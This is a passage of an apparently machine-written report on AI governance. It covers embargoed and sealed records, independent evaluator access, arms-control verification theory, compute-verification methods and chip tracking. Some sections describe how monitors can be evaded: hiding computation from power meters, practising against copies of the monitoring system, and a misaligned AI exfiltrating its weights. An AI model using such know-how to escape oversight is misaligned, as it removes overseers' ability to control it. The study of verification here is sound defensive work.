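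A government could apply the same principle to records of AI emergencies. It could withhold operational details for a year, say, and then publish them unless an independent body agreed to a single extension. Without an end date, secrecy can continue after it has any obvious use. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) describes how British officials refused for almost two years to acknowledge an order requiring Apple to keep access to users' cloud data, even though the press had widely reported it and Apple had withdrawn the encryption feature concerned from British customers. The government argued that even confirming the order's existence would harm national security. A tribunal rejected that argument in November 2026 and confirmed that the order existed.

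### Sealed records

A cryptographic fingerprint can stop officials from rewriting a record before they release it, which an embargo alone doesn't do. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a standard computer procedure, called a hash function, produces from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same string, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to reconstruct a file from its fingerprint or to make a second file that matches it.

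An agency that wanted to seal a record would attach a long random number to it and publish

fingerprint = H(record + random number),

where H is the hash function and the plus sign means joining the two together. It would keep the record and the number secret until the embargo ended, then release both. Anyone could recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the agency had not changed the record since the day it published the string. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, an outsider who suspected that a short record said either "breach" or "no breach" could compute both fingerprints and see which one matched.

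Anthropic and OpenAI could have used this method in December. They say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but outsiders cannot check because the companies are withholding the dates of discovery. If each company had published a fingerprint of its first internal report when it made the discovery, it could later have shown how long it took to warn the government. The fingerprint would have revealed nothing about the report's contents or the algorithm.

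A fingerprint proves only that a record has not changed, so the record could have been false from the beginning. An agency might also prepare two versions, publish both fingerprints and later open only the more flattering version. Numbering the entries and requiring the agency to open every one would prevent that. If the agency published one fingerprint each week, even in quiet weeks, rivals could not infer an emergency from the appearance of a new fingerprint.

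The agency might also lose the record or refuse to open it. To guard against this, it could leave encrypted copies with five trustees, perhaps in different countries, and divide the key so that any three could open the file together. As with shutdown signatures, the numbers matter because three allied trustees could open the file early, and three obstructive ones could keep it closed.

Auditors can check entries before the embargo ends. If 5% of the entries are false and auditors examine 50 chosen at random, they have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of picking at least one false entry, though they still have to recognise it. Random checks can't reveal events the agency never recorded, so finding those requires whistleblowers or other records to compare, such as a company's own log of the warnings it sent.

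### Reviewers with confidential access

Some information is too sensitive to publish even after several years. Reviewers could read it privately and publish their conclusions, as METR did with Anthropic's withheld examples. The public never saw those examples but learned that they made the company's monitoring look weaker, which is much more useful than a redaction alone.

Companies made such access more regular in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research,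 Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

How much these terms protect the public record depends on how the companies use them. Removing one sentence could change a report's meaning, even if the company calls the redaction narrow. Reviewers could guard against this by marking every redaction and stating whether the missing material would make a reader more or less worried. Delays should also have a final deadline, or a company could block publication by repeatedly requesting more time. A company that controls access can still decline to renew it after a critical report, which gives reviewers a reason to soften their criticism.

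Governments can check one another in a similar way. Whitehouse's confirmation gave the public a second opinion on the December discovery, although it came from a close American ally that had learned of the discovery from the NSA. A Chinese or Brazilian reader would have good reason to want reviewers from elsewhere. Admitting them would increase the risk of a leak and might be illegal. According to Reuters, the NSA is considering whether to require American security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography. One source warned that some foreign cryptographers might lose the right to read their own research if it were classified. Reviewers from a single country can check that country's records for its own citizens, but they can't give other states the comparable evidence that slow monitoring needs.

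### Secret plans with public triggers

A government could publish its rules for invoking secrecy while keeping its emergency plans secret. The rules would state which events justify secrecy, who may invoke it, how long it may last and what the government must publish afterwards. Citizens could judge whether officials had followed the rules, and a rival government would have less reason to mistake routine silence for preparation for war.

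The United States already does something like this with software flaws that its agencies discover. In 2017 the White House published the charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under which officials decide whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw or keep it secret for spying and military use. The charter lists the agencies that take part and the considerations they must weigh, but the individual decisions stay secret.

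The results are hard to judge from outside. In 2025 the journalist Kim Zetter reported the first official figures, which showed that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023 but not how many it had kept secret. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether it usually disclosed the flaws it found. An attacker would have learned very little from the number kept secret. An AI emergency agency could report each year how many times it had invoked secrecy, how many cases remained sealed and when each embargo would end.

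Public triggers are difficult to word. Precise ones will miss emergencies that nobody foresaw. A phrase such as "threat to national security" covers almost anything, including events that would only embarrass the government. If everyone can observe a trigger, rivals also learn when an emergency has begun, so a government may prefer to wait some weeks before announcing that it has used the rules.

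The NSA has proposed restrictions on cryptography research, but there are no public rules yet on what would bring work under them or when they would end. Reuters could not establish whether the restrictions would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. The companies have seen the proposals, but other researchers cannot tell whether their work would be restricted or for how long.

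## Inspection that proves compliance without exposing secrets

METR's reviewers read Anthropic's confidential examples because the company chose to give them access. A state that admits a rival's inspectors takes a bigger risk, since the inspectors work for a government that may one day attack it. But the rival has little reason to limit its own AI projects if it can't check what the state is doing. This is the transparency-security tradeoff, in which access that proves compliance also reveals things a rival could exploit.

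### Two requirements that may not meet

Arms control could spare both sides the cost of an arms race, yet states rarely agree to it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) blame the monitoring that a deal needs. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side gains a military advantage it would rather use than keep the deal. If no level of access meets both requirements, no deal can hold, even if it would leave both states better off.

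In their model, one state may secretly arm while another watches. In each period, arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*, and the watching state detects an attempt with probability *τ*. A deal creates a surplus *S*, from which the watching state can reward compliance. *G* is how much better off the first state would be newly armed than caught and punished. A factor *δ*, slightly below 1, discounts the future. If the watching state relies on its own spies and satellites, a deal can hold if and only if

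*δ* × [*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *δ* × *λ* × *G* − *k*.

The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the expected profit from arming. With *δ* = 0.95, *λ* = 0.1, *S* = 1, *G* = 10 and *k* = 0.3, the watching state must detect at least 65% of attempts. If its own intelligence detects only 40%, it also needs inspections. But if inspections thorough enough to reach 65% would also show it how to win a war quickly, there is no deal. A method that proves the same thing while revealing less might make it safe for the other state to accept such inspections, although the required detection rate would still be 65%.

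Coe and Vaynman find the tradeoff in three cases that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to keep watch on Germany. Limits on large warships did better because spies could check compliance. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics, but Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements mainly because neither side will accept inspections thorough enough to satisfy the other side's hawks.

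### The test-ban talks and the inspectors in Iraq

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit suspicious sites. Washington asked for seven inspections a year and Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, not the science. Each visit was also an opportunity to spy.

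The extra visits would have raised the chance of inspecting the site of a real test. Suppose that 20 tremors a year look suspicious and four of them are really tests. Three random inspections would have a 51% chance of reaching at least one test, and seven would have an 85% chance. The calculation doesn't determine which chance is good enough. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

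UN weapons inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War show what a suspicious government may fear from inspectors. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive visits. Coe and Vaynman conclude that it did so because it expected the United States to use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, rather than because it had weapons to hide. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence services had spent three years placing agents and eavesdropping equipment in the inspection teams without the UN agency's knowledge. The military analyst William Arkin argued that the inspectors' work had also helped American planners choose targets for air strikes in December 1998.

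UN weapons inspectors did not return for nearly four years. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections contributed to the war in 2003 because they never reassured other governments that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes. Iraq's obstruction of inspections therefore protected it from spying but also made it look guilty.

### Technologies with civilian and military uses

The tradeoff is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two properties. "Distinguishability" is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which determines how much monitoring a deal needs. "Integration" is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy, which determines how much else an inspector might see.

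| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles: states can choose among many ways to monitor | Warships and aircraft: states accept only limited access, but need less |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: states need intensive inspections and can tolerate them | Drones and cyber weapons: states reach almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last of these combinations a "dead zone". Their evidence fits the theory well, but several technologies in the dead zone are fairly new, so states may not want to limit them yet. Vaynman and Volpe answer that treaties can include flexible terms to deal with uncertainty, and that states have also failed to control some well-understood weapons.

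Daley places AI computing between these groups. A large data centre is big and fixed in place, like a missile silo, and uses a lot of electricity. But one cluster of chips may serve a chatbot, an intelligence agency and a weapons laboratory in the same week, so an inspector checking for one forbidden activity may learn about all the permitted ones.

### What a data centre's records prove and leak

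Inspectors can sometimes check compliance with one physical measurement. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, American inspectors used neutron detectors to distinguish a banned Soviet missile with three warheads from a permitted one with a single warhead, without opening either. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite that treaty as a precedent but point out that AI has no comparable physical measurements. An inspector has to combine several records, each of which reveals more than is needed to check compliance.

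| Record | What it helps to prove | What it may leak |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How much computing a site could do | How fast a state could expand its AI effort; where to strike |
| Power records | Roughly how busy the site was | Outages, working patterns and the reliability of the supply |
| Network traffic | Whether chips worked together; what entered and left | Customers' data, the site's layout and, if copied in full, the model itself |
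| Training logs | What a particular run did and how much compute it used | Model design, training methods and research plans |

Records that better prove compliance also tend to reveal more secrets. A complete training log could be used to check almost anything about a training run, but it would also let a rival copy much of the work. A chip count reveals less, but it can't show what the chips did, and it is still sensitive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares declaring who owns computing power with sharing the locations of nuclear bases. The United States and Russia have exchanged such locations under arms control treaties, which suggests that rivals can sometimes accept this kind of disclosure.

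Baker and colleagues also separate three questions that inspectors have to answer: whether declared work matches its description and follows the rules, whether the same chips did any undeclared work, and whether the state has other chips it never declared. Records from a known site can help answer the first two, but finding undeclared chips elsewhere requires different methods.

### Daley's feedback loop

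Daley argues that better analysis can make agreement harder, even though it could let inspectors learn more from fewer records. Daley's example is a deal in which the United States and China declare every training run above a compute threshold in advance and allow monitoring of it. Neither has to stop, but each gets some warning of what the other is doing.

The inspected state worries about what its rival could infer from the records, so it hands over fewer. The rival is then less certain that the state is complying. Politicians and officials who dislike the agreement use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more access, which makes the inspected state worry more about spying. Better AI analysis speeds up this cycle because it can extract secrets from records that once seemed harmless. For example, a series of compliance reports might reveal how often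 a laboratory starts new experiments, especially when combined with satellite pictures and job advertisements. A rival can also store the records and analyse them again with future systems.

Suppose inspectors need seven kinds of record to catch cheating reliably, and the inspected state can safely release eight, so a deal is possible. Better software then lets the inspectors manage with five, but it also reveals so much more that the state can safely release only four. A deal is no longer possible, even though the inspectors have become more capable. If the safe number had fallen only to six, a deal would still be possible. Daley describes a mechanism but provides no measurements, so the argument shows that better analysis can narrow the room for agreement, not that it usually will.

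Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that states could agree without inspections, as they did on warships, if satellites and public information were enough to detect large training runs. Better analysis makes this more likely when applied to information a rival already has, but it also makes inspection records more dangerous to share. Daley would add that the agreement still needs a shared interest in warning. A state that expects a small lead in AI to give it lasting dominance has little reason to tell its rival how far ahead it is.

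### How much a power meter can prove

A power meter reveals much less than a training log and works without any software that the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much it can prove. A meter records energy rather than operations, and the energy per operation varies with conditions that the operator controls. The same reading therefore fits many different amounts of computation. Kimpson and colleagues summarise the uncertainty as

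*β* = largest hidden computation the reading can't exclude / the machine's declared capacity.

Declared capacity is how many operations the machine could perform during the measured period in the number format its operator declared. A *β* of zero would mean that the meter rules out hidden work, and a *β* of 1 would mean that hidden work equal to the machine's whole declared capacity could go undetected. The value can exceed 1 because chips run some number formats faster than others.

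| What the inspector knows or assumes | Upper bound on *β* |
|---|---|
| The energy used, and that declared work ran in its declared format | 1.16 |
| Also: what the declared work costs when re-run under the same known chip settings | 0.34 |
| Also: hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two AI workloads tested | 0.071 |
| Also: the chip's background power stays within a narrower range | 0.059 |

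The worst case of 1.16 assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the cheater at the same time, which may be impossible on a real chip. In a laboratory test, Kimpson and colleagues hid computation equal to 0.41 of declared capacity, so the true worst case for a meter with only the information in the first row is between 0.41 and 1.16.

The much lower figures depend on strong conditions. Re-running the declared work helps only if the inspector knows the chip's operating settings, and nobody has a deployable way to observe them. Without that knowledge, the bound stays at about 1. The last two rows also assume certain things about what a cheat would do and how the chip behaves, and a real cheat might violate those assumptions. All the measurements come from one older chip, Nvidia's A100, and the study gives no bound for a whole data centre.

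Even the lowest figure would leave room for a lot of hidden work at a large site. An A100 can perform up to 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in a common training format. If the 0.059 bound held for each of 10,000 such chips, hidden work could add up to 10²⁴ operations in about nine weeks. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training above that level. With a bound of 1.16, reaching it would take about three days. Power readings could therefore support other evidence, but they would not be enough on their own to enforce such a threshold at a big data centre.

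### Re-running samples of declared work

Inspectors can check what a computation was by repeating part of it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a design for this. Equipment at the data centre records each job's inputs and outputs as the job runs. The operator keeps the records, and the inspector receives only their cryptographic fingerprints, as with sealed records of emergencies.

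The inspector then picks some records at random. The operator loads them, with the model and code, into sealed computers with no outside connection. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how the computers then check each record against its fingerprint, repeat the calculation, and check whether the result matches and the job followed the rules. They release only a signed pass-or-fail result for each record, so the inspector never sees the data, the model or the customer's question.

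Inspectors, like auditors of sealed records, can detect widespread cheating by checking a small random sample. If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of picking a false one, however many records there are. If one in ten thousand is false, the chance falls to 27%. Sampling is therefore better at detecting a forbidden training run, which produces many records, than a single forbidden request to a permitted model.

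It may still deter some small violations. Cankaya assumes that a cheating state wants to stay in the agreement and so has to avoid being caught even once. Cheating doesn't pay if

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain.

At a 27% chance of detection, the penalty for getting caught has to be nearly four times the expected gain to deter cheating. Sanctions might be large enough in an ordinary dispute, but probably not if the gain were a decisive lead in AI. A state could also build a copy of the monitoring system and practise evading it in secret before trying to evade the real one.

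False alarms are another weakness. Two honest runs of the same AI job can give slightly different results, because chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The sealed computers must tolerate small differences, but too much tolerance would let some false records pass. A hardware fault can also look like cheating. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of jobs a day. If one honest job in a million failed, a system screening two million jobs a day would raise about 730 false alarms a year.

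If the inspector treated every suspicious record as a breach, the agreement would soon collapse, but if operators could always blame a fault, they would have less reason to fear detection. Cankaya wants states to study common errors beforehand and agree on steps for disclosing more about a suspicious record until they know the cause. Coe and Vaynman's model doesn't show how serious this problem might be, because it assumes that monitoring never produces a false alarm.

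### Network taps

Re-running recorded work can verify only what was recorded, so inspectors also need some assurance that no work escaped recording. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every cable that connects a data centre's computers to the outside world. Each tap would receive all traffic in both directions, compute fingerprints of it, and send only the fingerprints to the inspector. If the inspector later challenged a fingerprint, the operator would have to produce the matching data and show which declared job it came from.

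Each side could suspect the other of building a secret feature into the tap, so the design doesn't require them to trust the same chip. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without any software, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspector. The operator can recompute the fingerprints and check that nothing else is leaving. The tap also standardises the timing and technical labels of messages so that neither side can easily use them to send a hidden signal.

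The taps monitor a data centre's network cables rather than its chips, so someone could still train a forbidden model inside but would have trouble sending it out through the cables. This would help against a misaligned AI system trying to send its weights abroad, but much less against a forbidden model that could do its work inside the data centre. Guards would have to stop people from carrying out storage devices or installing another connection. The taps also can't detect information hidden in the content of an ordinary-looking message, so the agreement would need rules on which content the site may send. The operator would have to store the original data for as long as inspectors might ask for it, which would create a large target for thieves.

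Cankaya and colleagues have designed this device but not built it. They estimate that a demonstration would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Connecting the device to a cluster of 100,000 chips would be a much larger job. However, the design would work with existing AI hardware, which would avoid the long wait for the chips with built-in controls that some shutdown proposals need.

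### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces an inspector that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. For example, a laboratory might prove that a training run stayed below a threshold without disclosing the model's design. Nuclear researchers are trying similar methods on physical objects. *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an imaging system meant to confirm that an object is a warhead while protecting its secret shape.

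The amount of computation in AI training makes it hard to prove compliance without exposing secrets. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes an earlier method called "proof-of-learning", which uses the random variation in training to produce a certificate that a model came from a particular training process. It also reports researcher Yonadav Shavit's view that zero-knowledge proofs are too inefficient for such large computations.

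Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that the obstacle comes from earlier researchers' approach. In their design, the laboratory privately fixes its training plan before training and publishes a fingerprint of it. During training, it also publishes fingerprints of intermediate results, while equipment observes the traffic between groups of chips. Software then produces proofs that training started and proceeded as planned and kept to agreed rules throughout. The software checks the same arithmetic that the chips performed, not an approximation of it.

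Peigné and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, until the middle of 2029, and to slow training by less than 10%. They list 13 open research and engineering problems, so both numbers are targets more than forecasts. The design covers only the pre-training of "dense" models, which use all their weights on every piece of data. A complete system would also have to cover the many large models that use only some of their weights at a time, and the other kinds of training that follow pre-training. A valid proof for one training run also can't show that the laboratory did not carry out another one elsewhere.

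If the method works, it would remove the need to expose records, even to sealed computers. Cankaya treats it as a possible replacement for re-running once it matures. Daley's objection would still apply. A proof can limit what an exchange reveals, under stated assumptions, but governments would still have to decide how much remaining doubt they should accept.

### A jointly trusted data centre

Until such proofs work, states need somewhere to run the sealed checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes Shavit's suggestion of a neutral cluster that both sides trust. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes using a similar facility, which both sides would verify, alongside simple monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres. It concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few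 years if they made a serious effort.

Using neutral ground would require the inspected state to send its most valuable files away from home. Cankaya would instead keep confidential data inside the monitored site, even when encrypted, and put the sealed computers there. The operator would then control the building, so guards and random inspections would have to prevent tampering. Cankaya also doubts that either side could ever fully trust a chip the other had made. Each would therefore use its own hardware for the sensitive steps, and the system would compare the answers, as with Aarne and Petrie's duplicate processors. A mismatch could mean a fault or an attack, so the parties would again face the problem of false alarms.

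Some of the necessary technology is already on sale. Lawfare reports that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support confidential computing, in which a protected area of the chip, called a secure enclave, hides data from the machine's owner and can sign a statement about the code it ran. Companies that trust Nvidia can use this, but a Chinese ministry that suspected the company of building an off-switch into the H20 would probably not trust Nvidia's enclaves. Cankaya expects rival states to reject any system that depends on one commercial supplier.

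Sealed computers can also be used to check claims that are hard to express as mathematics. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor reads private files inside an enclave and gives signed true-or-false answers, limited to about 80 bits of information per session. This could help people monitor a gradual loss of control. For instance, an auditor might confirm, without naming any customer, that people had reviewed most of a bank's AI loan decisions. The auditor could still misread the files, and a dishonest operator might write them to mislead it. The design does not yet run the most capable models inside an enclave, though that is a goal.

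The 80-bit limit protects large secrets much better than small ones. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 16 trillion bits, so copying it at 80 bits per session would take 200 billion sessions. But one answer is enough to reveal whether a data centre does military work. As well as limiting the amount of data, states would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance and count how many each side asked.

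Daley wants any such system to meet a standard called "filterability". The compliance result must be separable from everything else, and the inspected state must be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that shows how to measure and reduce leakage in six limited verification tasks. This work is useful because it lets researchers test for leakage rather than rely on inspectors' promises to avoid it. It doesn't show that a whole inspection system would withstand a hostile state, which could ask repeated questions and combine the answers with its own intelligence.

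### Building and testing a system in time

Nobody has combined these pieces into a working system between rival states. Researchers at the *AViD Workshop 2026* in May discussed confidential computing, zero-knowledge proofs, re-running, physical sensors and formal verification, which proves mathematically that software behaves as specified. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes tools it is building and asks governments and AI developers to decide which claims they most need to check. Without an answer, engineers may perfect a way to prove something that no treaty requires.

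Combining several imperfect methods may be more realistic than waiting for one that is sufficient on its own. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches, including features in chips, separate monitoring devices and reports from staff. Uppsala University (2026) reports a comparison of 31 arms control agreements in which the danger of the weapons was more closely related to the number of verification mechanisms than to how intrusive they were. This pattern does not prove that adding mechanisms works, but it suggests that states worried about a weapon tend to add more kinds of checks before they accept much deeper access. However, a rival could combine several harmless-looking records to infer a secret, so states would need to test what the whole set reveals.

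Daley suggests starting joint tests before governments have fixed their negotiating positions. The Group of Scientific Experts did this for nuclear testing, spending two decades on methods that states later included in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is changing too quickly for that timetable, so Daley proposes short rounds in which laboratories, chipmakers and government agencies measure what each method detects and what it leaks. A trusted panel could publish how often the monitors caught attacks while keeping the details of successful ones secret. This would help distinguish real flaws from objections raised to prevent any agreement.

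The tests should also measure speed, which matters most in a fast takeover. At the rate assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days. An audit at the end of the month could reveal a violation, but too late to stop the training or prevent anyone from copying the model. Daley therefore wants checks during training and a quick procedure for challenging suspicious results.

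Frequent reports would give earlier warning but might reveal when each experiment began and ended. Reporting on a fixed schedule would reduce this leak, as it would for an emergency agency's weekly fingerprints. The operator could send a message every hour, whether or not anyone was training a model, stating only whether the site had kept to the rules. A rival might still learn something about the laboratory's schedule from the first reported failure.

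## How compute monitoring can grow into surveillance

Even perfect inspection of declared data centres would miss undeclared chips. To enforce a limit on AI computing, governments would also have to track chips after their sale, find out who rents them and search for hidden sites. These methods could catch a dangerous project early, but they would also give governments information about more and more people, most of whom have nothing to do with dangerous AI.

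### Five layers of monitoring

| Layer | How it works | Whose activity it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Makers and buyers report each chip's serial number, owner and site | Companies that own AI chips |
| Location checks | A trusted server times a chip's reply to a signal | The same companies, if they move their hardware |
| Customer identity checks | Cloud companies record who rents chips and who owns the renter | Start-ups, universities and other customers |
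| Workload monitoring | Software or inspectors classify what the chips are doing | Anyone whose work or questions pass through the chips |
| Search for hidden sites | Analysts study satellite images, electricity records and tips | Electricity customers and employees, whether or not they use AI |

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how a location check works. A server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Because the signal can't travel faster than light,

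greatest possible distance = speed of light × delay / 2.

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, which rules out mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. A slow reply proves little, since a busy network also causes delays. One server can only place a chip within a circle, and adding more servers would narrow the area. The check reveals nothing about the data on the chip.

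A government that used only a registry and location checks might know that a company in Malaysia owns 5,000 chips and still has them in roughly the right place. It would need customer checks to learn who uses the chips, and workload monitoring to learn what they are used for. Privacy-preserving verification could let inspectors check a workload without seeing most of its details, but only at sites they already know about.

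### What the United States already monitors

The United States has begun to build some of these layers on its own, mainly to keep advanced chips away from China. The Chip Security Act, the tracking bill that preceded the H20 dispute, would accept inspections, company statements or location signals as evidence of where a chip is, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could meet them.

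That month a House committee passed a version that lets the Commerce Department choose the method and gives it up to a year to act. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill asks for "periodic" audits when only random ones would catch owners unprepared. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason. In November Congress was still negotiating whether to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

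Since 19 November 2026, a rule on remote access has required a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At half their maximum speed, they would perform 10²⁴ operations in about a month.

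The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also requires data centres to check their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from the licence requirement if they file monthly reports (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

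On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, which mostly rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove the identity and location of their chips to US auditors. The software estimates location from signal delays and other data that the servers report, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers just over 100,000 chips, a small fraction of the millions in use.

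None of these measures requires recording what ordinary people ask an AI system, but they do affect customers whom nobody suspects of smuggling. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a computer supplier with a Malaysian branch, supports the safeguards and would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval. But Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that he worries about "vilifying an entire region". Customers who had already passed background checks now face another round.

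### Why coverage widens

When people look for ways around a control, governments extend it to stop them. American officials said in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So when the United States later restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. The November rule narrows that gap, and as a result, companies that have never bought a chip must now show who their owners are.

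The rule already covers some ways around it. It counts connected data centres together, so a customer can't avoid the threshold by spreading its work across several of them. The commerce secretary can also add countries to the list of five after consulting another senior official. The remote-access rule exempts recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, from needing a licence. But to use the exemption, a data centre has to know what its customer is running, which moves it from checking identities towards monitoring workloads.

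A tool installed for one purpose can serve another. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, Fleet Intelligence was largely optional before November. In May, Nvidia was promoting it as a way for customers to see all their chips at once, monitor their condition and check for tampering. Six months later, some of those customers had to use it to satisfy a foreign government.

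Governments sometimes reduce coverage too. The November rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have created a worldwide licensing system and controlled the weights of some AI models. Industry and American allies had objected to the Diffusion Rule, and the government never enforced it. Political resistance can therefore stop an expansion, at least when it affects large companies and friendly states. Individual researchers and cloud customers may find it harder to resist.

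### How small a site outsiders can find

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three jobs: keeping monitored sites within the rules, getting every new chip into a monitored site, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect finding hidden chips to become impossible first. Inspectors can keep monitoring known chips even if the compute threshold falls, and new chips come from a handful of companies, but smaller hidden sites are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings.

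Satellites can find most sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts of power, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. At that size, the cooling towers or chillers look too large for the building. In one open study, a classifier detected every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed every site below that. The estimate of 10,000 is based on that study alone, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

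The estimate also assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the upper end would be hard to conceal. Sales records help somewhat. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the remaining chips but leave about a million unaccounted for.

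Electricity records have a similar limit. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to look into each one. A site with 100 H100s draws about 0.1 megawatts, as do millions of ordinary businesses. To find such a site from its electricity use, an agency would have to examine the records of a great many shops, offices and clinics.

### When the same task needs fewer chips

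Because better algorithms reduce the compute a task needs, a government that wants to keep controlling a particular capability has to lower its threshold over time. If a task needs *N*₀ H100-equivalents now and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the requirement reaches *N* after

*t* = ln(*N*₀ / *N*) / ln(*r*) years.

Suppose that a task needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today and a third as many each year:

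| H100-equivalents needed | Years from now | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 | A very large site that is difficult to hide |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | Cooling equipment too large for the building |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 6.3 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 8 | 8.6 | Almost nothing |

The threefold rate is an assumption. It is close to a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen 2.8-fold a year. Their data ended in 2023, and the rate may have changed since. Reaching eight chips would take 13.6 years if the requirement halved each year, and 4.1 years if it fell tenfold each year.

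The table also keeps the length of the job fixed, but someone willing to wait ten times as long might manage with a tenth of the chips. Newer hardware also makes detection harder. If new chips do twice as much computing per watt, a 10-megawatt site holds 20,000 H100-equivalents, so satellites could miss larger clusters than they do now.

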